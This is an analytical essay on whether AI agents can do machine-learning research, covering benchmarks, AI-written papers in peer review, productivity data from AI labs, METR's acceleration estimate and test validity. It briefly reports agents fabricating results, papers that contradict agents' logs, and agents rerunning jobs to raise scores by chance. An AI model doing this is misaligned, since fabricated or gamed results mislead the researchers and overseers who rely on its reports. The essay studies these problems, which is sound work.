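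None of the five models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The scores are normalised, so 0.523 doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 solved half of the problems.

Mini-Frontier-Lab, a December 2026 benchmark from Meta and four universities, raises doubts about whether agents have mastered even the engineering. Its 29 tasks are taken from the work of an AI laboratory and range from training a language model from scratch to running a finished assistant. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* that the best agent, Fable 5.2, met the standard of human experts in only 3.4% of its attempts. This result is compatible with the shadow evaluations, because an agent can get every experiment to run without doing the work as well as an expert.

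| Trial | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.6 Sol on one question |
| InnovationEval | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 with the paper memorised |
| ResearchArena | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 |
| Into the Unknown | Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| FrontierML | Five models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |

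The first four trials don't include Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so their results may already understate what the best agents can do. However, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees when given tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

### AI-written papers in peer review

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, which seems to contradict these results. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, wrote three papers that its developers submitted to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that a paper by its system, Zochi, was accepted into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, though people helped prepare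 the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

An acceptance shows that a system can sometimes write a paper that reviewers consider good enough under ordinary conditions. No system could do that a few years earlier. It doesn't show how often the system succeeds, because developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would get at least one accepted with probability

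$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, which avoids this problem, but one success in three is consistent with almost any success rate.

Peer review is also unreliable for human papers. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. A scientist with many publications has passed review many times, so luck matters much less to that record than to a single accepted paper by an AI system.

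Reviewers also don't usually rerun the experiments. They can judge whether a paper's argument makes sense, but they may not notice that the code never produced the reported numbers. This weakness is tolerable when most authors are honest, but some of the agents in ResearchArena fabricated results often enough to make it serious.

Reviews by recruited experts are more informative if the developers publish all of them. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated research system whose developers collected 282 expert reviews of 140 of its papers. A few of the papers were strong, but the experts gave much lower marks than an automated reviewer did.

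### Why have proofs gone better?

Language models have recently done original research of the highest quality in mathematics and theoretical computer science. For example, in October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any values of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. It held that the time needed grows exponentially with *n*, but the systems found algorithms that take time 2^o(n), meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

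Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. These results make it hard to argue that language models fail at machine-learning research because they can't have new ideas.

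A reliable checker could explain much of the difference. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of an agent's attempts at a problem is any good. If the checker never accepts a wrong proof, the agent can keep trying until something passes, and whatever passes is right. Now suppose that the agent relies instead on the AI reviewer from the ResearchArena study, which accepted 76% of the human papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If the reviewer treats good and bad attempts in the same way, the share of good work among the attempts it accepts is

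$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.76}{0.001 \times 0.76 + 0.999 \times 0.52} \approx 0.0015,$$

or about one in 685. More attempts would give the agent more good work, but it would be buried in hundreds of times as much bad work that the reviewer had also approved.

A proof checker also helps during training, because developers can reward a model for every proof that passes. They have no equally dependable way to reward it for choosing a good experiment.

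Results within machine learning mostly fit this explanation. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human baselines when a program could score every attempt, including one to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Agents in InnovationEval failed despite having scores, but those scores took many GPU-hours to produce and varied by chance, so the agents could raise them by rerunning the same method. Lean, by contrast, gives the same result every time and can check each part of a proof separately, so an agent learns where an argument fails.

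The checker isn't the only difference. An internal Anthropic model from October 2026 may be much better than Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the mathematical projects were also much larger. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), although a mathematician disputes where the method came from. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, compared with 144 hours for the main agent in each shadow evaluation. Companies also announce the famous problems their models solve but not all the ones they attempt, whereas the trials of machine-learning research report every failure.

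The mathematical problems also came with a precise statement of what would settle them, which researchers in most machine-learning work have to figure out for themselves. Even with the six-point drop, where retraining with one change reversed is a fairly good test of whether that change was the cause, the engineer first has to suspect the right change.

Synthetic Sciences could use FrontierML to measure how much the checker matters by running the same model twice on each problem with the same budget, once under the current conditions and once with access to a score calculated on separate data in the same way as the final one. If the model did far better with the score, its main weakness would be judging its own progress. If it did no better, the weakness would be in finding or carrying out ideas, and a reliable checker alone wouldn't be enough to match the success that models have had with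 proofs.

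## What do measurements of AI use at work show?

The agents in the open-ended trials worked alone. In an AI company, an agent usually works for a researcher who can redirect it, and a workplace evaluation measures how much difference the agent makes in that setting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires direct evidence from inside companies.

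Such evidence comes from five main designs:

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI changed how long particular tasks took | Stops working if people refuse to do tasks without AI |
| Usage log | How much people use agents, and for what | Heavy use may produce little |
| Success rate on assigned tasks | How often agents finish work that people really wanted done | People choose which tasks to hand over |
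| Staff survey | How the work has changed, as staff experience it | People misjudge their own speed |
| Estimate for the whole organisation | Whether the company's models are improving faster than before | Many things other than AI could be the cause |

### Randomised trials

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source software projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The tasks with and without AI should therefore have been about equally hard, so a large difference in average time would probably be due to the tools.

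In METR (2025), the developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI would have taken them 119 minutes with it, but they would have thought it took about 80.

The slowdown is now a historical result, which METR described as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. People who know a project well also have less to gain from help than newcomers do. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason for caution about any figure based on such impressions.

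In February 2026, METR reported from a follow-up that newer models did seem to speed developers up materially. It also concluded that the trial method had become unreliable.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to make that work much faster and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 120 minutes without AI. AI cuts five of them to 30 minutes and the other five to 110. The true saving is 42%, but if the developer withholds the first five, the measured saving is only 8%. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

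The other problem was that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer needs 90 minutes to do a task by hand, but can finish three such tasks in two hours by supervising agents on all of them at once. A trial that times each task separately would show each one taking a third longer with AI, even though the developer more than doubled their output by doing four and a half hours' work in two.

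One study in METR's *Notes* used 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. Such records can easily exaggerate the time saved, because people also ask agents to do things they would never have spent hours doing themselves.

Even a perfect version of METR's trial would measure only how long individual software tasks take, not how quickly research gets done. A research group that codes twice as fast may still spend most of its week waiting for experiments to finish.

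### Why agent runtime isn't research output

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. The total includes agents working in parallel and subagents, which are agents that other agents start.

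The figure measures only how long agents ran, so it doesn't show that each researcher now has the equivalent of three extra colleagues. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a command that doesn't work adds as much to the figure as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval would have added to it every time they reran the same training job to try to get a better score by chance.

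Runtime can also understate what agents do. If a new model needs one hour for a job that took the old model three, runtime falls by two-thirds while the amount of finished work stays the same. So without knowing what the agents finished, we can't tell whether runtime overstates or understates their work. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), sensibly lists agent usage under "inputs", separately from outputs such as code and experiments.

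The cost of the agents gives a little more evidence of their value. In August, the median researcher used over $600 worth of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used over $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. A company would be unlikely to allow this if the agents were useless. But OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, and researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to stop an agent that probably won't succeed.

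Counting what the agents produce is better than counting their hours, though output can also rise for other reasons. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the figure is still informative, because if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

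A simple example shows how eight can turn into two. Suppose coding makes up a third of a researcher's job, and output grows with the cube root of the amount of code when the effort spent on everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives

$$8^{1/3} = 2$$

times as much output. If half of the new code is padding, the useful increase is only fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. The answer depends heavily on the quality of the code, which Kwa assumes rather than measures, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

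I find other evidence from OpenAI more persuasive because nobody set out to produce it. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over the questions. These declines suggest that agents now handle a fair amount of ordinary debugging. They don't show how often the agents' fixes are right, and they don't cover faults that nobody noticed, since researchers wouldn't have brought those to office hours.

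### How often agents finish real tasks

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because a person still has to define the task, a system could meet this definition and fail both shadow evaluations.

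OpenAI had an AI agent read the records of real research tasks, judge whether each one had succeeded, and estimate how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the latest six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

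The November figures cover work that agents finished without any human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates at least doubled in seven months. They also differ greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

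Exam scores can't account for that range, because a model has the same score whether it is watching a training run or writing serving code, yet it does one three times as reliably as the other. The 79% for watching a run is surprisingly high, given that agents got that job badly wrong in the neuroscience study. Still, failing one time in five could be expensive when a training run costs millions of dollars.

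OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours, whereas METR's tests give leading models a horizon of about a working week. The two numbers measure different things because METR's tasks have success criteria set in advance, while OpenAI's come from ordinary work, where a researcher may forget to mention something or change the goal halfway through. The October figures also exclude any task that needed even one small correction from a person.

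The success rate falls less steeply with length than a constant failure rate would predict. Taking three and six hours as the midpoints of the two bands, doubling the length should square the chance of success:

$$0.46^2 \approx 0.21.$$

The actual rate was 35%. Agents may be better at keeping a long task going than the simple theory implies. The rate could also reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate, since they probably hand over a day-long task only if it looks suitable for an agent.

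The overall success rate can also stay level while models improve, because researchers may give a better model harder work. Sorting tasks by length helps with this, but two four-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks with no clear outcome, so its success rate may not hold for all tasks. If 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and agents succeed at 30 of those, the reported success rate is 50%, but the rate for all 100 could be anything from 30% to 70%. The omitted tasks are also unlikely to be typical, because it is much easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an explanation for a six-point drop in a model's score is correct.

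### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap, and staff can report things that logs don't record, such as which jobs they now hand to an agent and what still holds them up. But their estimates of how much faster they have become may be unreliable, since the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether they had sped up or slowed down.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 20 people a single answer is five percentage points. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

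Even an accurate answer can be hard to interpret, because "four times as productive" has several possible meanings. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a strict one, in which AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

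A researcher could honestly report a large speedup on one task even though their work as a whole speeds up much less. If coding takes half of the working week and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times faster overall.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

A company cares more about whether its models get better sooner than about hours saved. From August to October 2026, METR tried to measure this at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the size of Anthropic's staff and their use of AI.

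METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

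METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. This share is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

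An index alone can't show what caused an acceleration. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three measures of capability around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress was two to three times as fast among those models as among the others, possibly because of a new training method rather than faster researchers. A fourth measure, from the practical machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration, so a faster rise in general scores needn't mean a faster rise in machine-learning skill.

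Much of METR's evidence for the 80% figure is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it saw, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but readers can't check the conclusions it drew from that evidence.

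There are still reasons to give METR's judgment some weight. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the company's models, and it kept control of its conclusions. The result also seems to have surprised METR, whose team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, METR depends on companies for access, and says it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. It also never tried the unreleased models itself.

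Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models rule that out, but their scores come from Anthropic.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign if AI plausibly caused it. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures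 that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

No existing method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. With an interval like the 1.5 to 2.8 in METR's own assessment, Anthropic could accurately have said "about two," but "not yet two" implied a precision it didn't have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

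Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose that each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, it still supplies 0.5, so doubling the total rate of progress from 1 to 2 requires better methods to supply 1.5, three times their old contribution.

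Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so three times the progress requires nine times the work. Cotra's range is four to nine times the work before accounting for the easiest ideas being found first, and rises to about ten times after. Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report.

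I don't think that agreement adds much, because self-reports are so unreliable and the calculation is so sensitive to its starting point. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure for all developers' models, the same steps give

$$\left(\frac{1.4 - 0.5}{0.5}\right)^2 = 1.8^2 \approx 3.2$$

instead of nine. The general point survives, though. If AI is the cause, even a modest acceleration of the whole company requires a large gain in what its researchers can do.

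### Why do agents help so much if they fail at whole projects?

Agents keep failing to complete research projects by themselves, so it seems odd that they could greatly speed up research at Anthropic and OpenAI. One possible explanation is that the companies have much stronger models than the ones outsiders test. They do have unreleased models, and they can afford to run far more copies of them.

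But this is unlikely to be the main reason. METR's assessment took Anthropic's internal models into account and still found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. In October, OpenAI's agents working inside the company finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If secret models could already run whole projects, both results should have been much better.

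The evidence fits better with researchers dividing up the work, delegating the well-defined parts and judging the results. OpenAI describes nearly this division in its own research, where people set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, while agents write code, monitor runs and give technical help. OpenAI also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weaker evidence for this division than it seems, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines.

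An agent can be very useful in this arrangement and still be hopeless alone. Suppose a project consists of ten three-hour tasks, all of which have to succeed, and an agent completes each with a probability of 46%. If the results are independent, the agent will finish the whole project with probability

$$0.46^{10} \approx 0.0004,$$

or about once in 2,400 attempts. Now suppose that a researcher spends 20 minutes checking each task and redoes the ones that failed. The checking takes 3.3 hours and the repairs about 16.2, so the project takes the researcher under 20 hours instead of 30. The agent fails more than half the time and still saves a third of the work.

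The calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure, and the saving would be worth much less if some errors went unnoticed. It also leaves out changing the plan, the most valuable thing a person can do. In the shadow evaluations, nobody could tell the agent that its question was still promising and that it should start again, which might have taken a researcher only a few minutes.

Human direction and delegation are hard to separate because the same person usually does both. A trial could separate them by giving some agents a project that an expert has already divided into well-defined tasks, and others the undivided project and a short daily conversation with the expert. Until someone runs that trial, we won't know how much direction an agent needs to get from a rejected paper to an acceptable one.

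METR's estimate is also consistent with both findings, because it covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could improve at such tasks twice as fast as before without getting better at choosing a research question. METR is uncertain how these scores relate to wider real-world ability.

The division of labour may not last long. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make important contributions to model training by itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

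## What evidence would show that an exam predicts competence?

AI companies record how well their agents do real work, and anyone can give the same models an exam, but nobody seems to have published a study comparing the two sets of results for machine learning. A single correlation wouldn't settle whether an exam predicts competence, because an exam can guide some decisions well and others poorly.

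### Validity depends on the use

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*). On this view, validity is not a fixed property of a test, although people often call tests "valid" as if it were.

Cronbach and Meehl described four ways to support an inference from test scores. A researcher can correlate the scores with a later outcome, correlate them with something measured at the same time, check that the questions are a fair sample of the subject, or build up evidence that the scores reflect something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. An employer who only wants to predict an outcome can test skill with toy blocks, if that skill predicts good work.

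They also warned that the criterion used to check a test may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A psychologist who checks a test of rigidity against that rating is comparing two imperfect measures. Expert grades for research have the same weakness, as the disagreements between NeurIPS committees show.

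In 1989, Samuel Messick replaced the separate types of validity with five sources of evidence: the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how the questions relate to one another, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of testing (Cook and Hatala, 2016, *Validation of educational assessments*). But his list gives little help in deciding which evidence to collect first. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument for a particular use of the scores. The tester writes down every assumption needed to get from the answers to the decision, and tests the most doubtful ones first.

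*Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* adds that evidence of a test's validity for one group or purpose doesn't automatically apply to another. Evidence that an exam identifies medical students who are ready to pass a course doesn't justify using it to license doctors. So a century of research on human employees can't validate a machine-learning exam for language models. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that people who test AI systems should put predictive validity first and ask whether tests made for people work on AI at all.

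### From an answer to a decision

Suppose a model answers 276 of 300 questions (92%) correctly on a machine-learning exam, and a manager therefore lets it investigate drops in score without supervision. Kane's approach divides the manager's reasoning into four steps.

| Step | Assumption | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to a score | The marking is right | Experts re-mark a sample and check the answer key |
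| From the score to all such questions | The 300 questions are a fair sample, and new to the model | A sampling plan, contamination tests and a second set of questions |
| From exam questions to real work | Models with higher scores do the work better | Results on practical tasks that experts graded separately |
| From real work to a decision | A model this good should work unsupervised | The cost of its mistakes, and how well the alternatives do |

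Faulty marking can pass an agent that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which such agents passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. Testing a do-nothing agent takes very little effort, and every practical benchmark should include this check.

The second step depends partly on sample size. A score of 92% on 300 questions has a standard error of only about 1.6 points. But the standard error measures only the luck in which questions were chosen. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model has seen the questions before, or that the examiner forgot to include any about data preparation.

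The step from exam performance to real work is the most doubtful for a machine-learning exam. The medical exam did badly at this step when Alaa's team compared it with real patients' cases.

A test can pass the first three steps and still be a bad basis for a decision. Cook and Hatala's example is the PSA blood test, which is strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because many men without cancer have high PSA levels and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. Similarly, even an exam that predicts competence well could be a poor reason to leave a model unsupervised if one undetected mistake would ruin a multimillion-dollar training run.

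In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that what a score means and whether to use it are different concerns that need different methods, and objects to putting both under one word. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, since the manager needs both kinds of evidence whatever they are called.

### What benchmark designers usually check

A review by Bean and colleagues shows how much of this evidence benchmark designers normally collect. The team started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

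| What the paper includes | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability being measured | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Of these, the comparison with a more realistic setting comes closest to being evidence that exam performance carries over to work, and more than two-thirds of the papers lack it. Even the definitions are less settled than they look, because nearly half of them concern abilities that researchers define in conflicting ways.

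These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read a sample of 46 papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean's team recommends that designers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study the errors and justify the benchmark's relevance. This is good advice, but most of it concerns the first two steps. An exam could meet nearly all of these recommendations and still fail to predict which model can find the cause of a six-point drop.

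Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim instead of the test. If a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The same score can therefore support a narrow claim but not a broad one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by four of the same researchers, reduces the method to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

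The claim that models with higher exam scores find the cause of more score drops is easier to support than the claim that a model is competent at machine learning. The first is about something measurable, so one good study of predictive validity could support it, even if nobody can define what the exam measures. Competence is a construct that can't be measured directly, so supporting the second claim would require many different tasks whose results agree with one another, and some theory of why they agree.

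### Designing the missing study

It is better to start by testing the narrower claim that, among models released in the same year, those with higher exam scores do better practical work. Researchers have few agreed rules for doing this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, but left out the testing of agents, a field that has only recently begun to develop good practice.

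The researchers would first write several hundred new exam questions to a plan covering each part of the work. They would keep the questions private and give them to every model within a few days, since a developer could train on the questions once they reach its servers. A few questions should be unanswerable, to catch the kind of fault behind GPT-4's perfect score on MIT questions. The exam should have two equivalent halves so that the researchers can measure how consistent its scores are.

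Researchers would then test at least 20 models from as many developers as possible, all with the same scaffold, time limit and budget. Repeating some tasks with a second scaffold would show whether the first one favoured particular models.

A study should test models with a wide range of ability and analyze the best ones separately. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined how well average MMLU scores support claims that one model is better than another. It called a comparison fragile if the gap was negligible, if the leader won in at most 60% of subjects, or if dropping at most a fifth of the subjects could reverse the order. Fragile comparisons were most common among the top ten models. Using all 57 subjects instead of seven hardly helped, so making an exam longer may not be enough to separate the leaders.

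Exam scores would be compared with performance on about 40 practical tasks from unpublished projects. Some tasks could be to diagnose real score drops whose cause the team has since found, and others could be to answer research questions from unreleased papers. A few of the drops should be noise, so that an agent that always claims to have found a bug loses marks.

The experts would not know whether a person or a model had produced a result, or which model, unlike the graders in the shadow evaluations. The experts should also get the code and logs, because agents' papers often contradict the agents' own records.

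At least two experts should grade each result, and the researchers should report how well they agree. Caban recommends Krippendorff's alpha for ordered grades like these:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between graders and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For ordered grades, alpha treats a 2 and a 3 as closer than a 1 and a 6. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company can deploy a system. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share across the whole field could be quite different.

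Before anyone runs the practical tasks, the researchers should publish their predictions and their method of analysis. Otherwise they could try many ways of scoring the exam and report the one that worked. If they tried ten unrelated sub-scores, none of which had any real link to practical work, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test of significance is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

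### What 20 models can show

Twenty models sounds like a lot, since each one has to attempt 40 long tasks. For estimating a correlation it is very few.

The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

If the observed correlation is 0.5, *z* is 0.549, and with 20 models the standard error is 0.243. The 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.074 to 1.025, which corresponds to correlations of 0.07 to 0.77. The exam could therefore be nearly useless as a predictor, or it could predict competence better than any hiring test does for people. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.4 to 0.6 would take more than 200 models.

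This calculation is still optimistic because it treats every model as independent. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so they tend to have the same strengths. A rough correction from survey statistics is to divide the number of models by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of models in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of models in the same family. With five families of four models and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 20 models count as 20/2.5 = 8 independent models. The interval for the same observed correlation is then about −0.32 to 0.89. Adding a sixth developer's best model would usually help more than adding a fifth model from a developer already in the study.

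Unreliable measurements cause a different problem. If the true correlation is 0.7, the exam's reliability is 0.6 and that of the practical tasks is 0.5, the researchers can expect to observe

$$0.7 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.38.$$

Dividing the observed correlation of 0.38 by √(0.6 × 0.5) recovers 0.7, but it also widens the interval. With 20 models, the interval goes from −0.07 to 0.71 before the correction and from −0.13 to 1.29 after it. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the corrected estimate is still too imprecise to be useful.

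Better measurements would. If extra questions are as good as the existing ones, making a test *k* times as long raises its reliability from *R* to

$$\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}.$$

Using six times as many questions would raise the exam's reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 at little cost. Raising the practical tasks' reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 would take four times as many tasks, which is expensive. With both improvements, the measured correlation would be about 0.59 if the true correlation were 0.7. Cook and Hatala point out that reliability also tends to be lower when examinees are similar, so the researchers have to measure it among the models they want to compare.

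### Does the exam add anything?

An exam has incremental validity only if adding its scores improves predictions of competence based on a model's release date and its score on a general index such as Epoch AI's.

To test this, researchers would fit one formula that predicts practical results from date and index, then another that also includes exam scores. Suppose the first accounts for 60% of the variation in practical results and the second for 64%. With 20 models, a gain at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five even if exam scores didn't improve the predictions. Researchers would need about 80 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size.

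The index also measures general capability imperfectly, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.7 with practical results, 0.9 with the index and 0.8 with the exam, and the three are otherwise unrelated. The exam then has no special connection to machine-learning work, but it still has a partial correlation of about 0.20 with the results after researchers control for the index, because it is a second noisy measurement of general capability.

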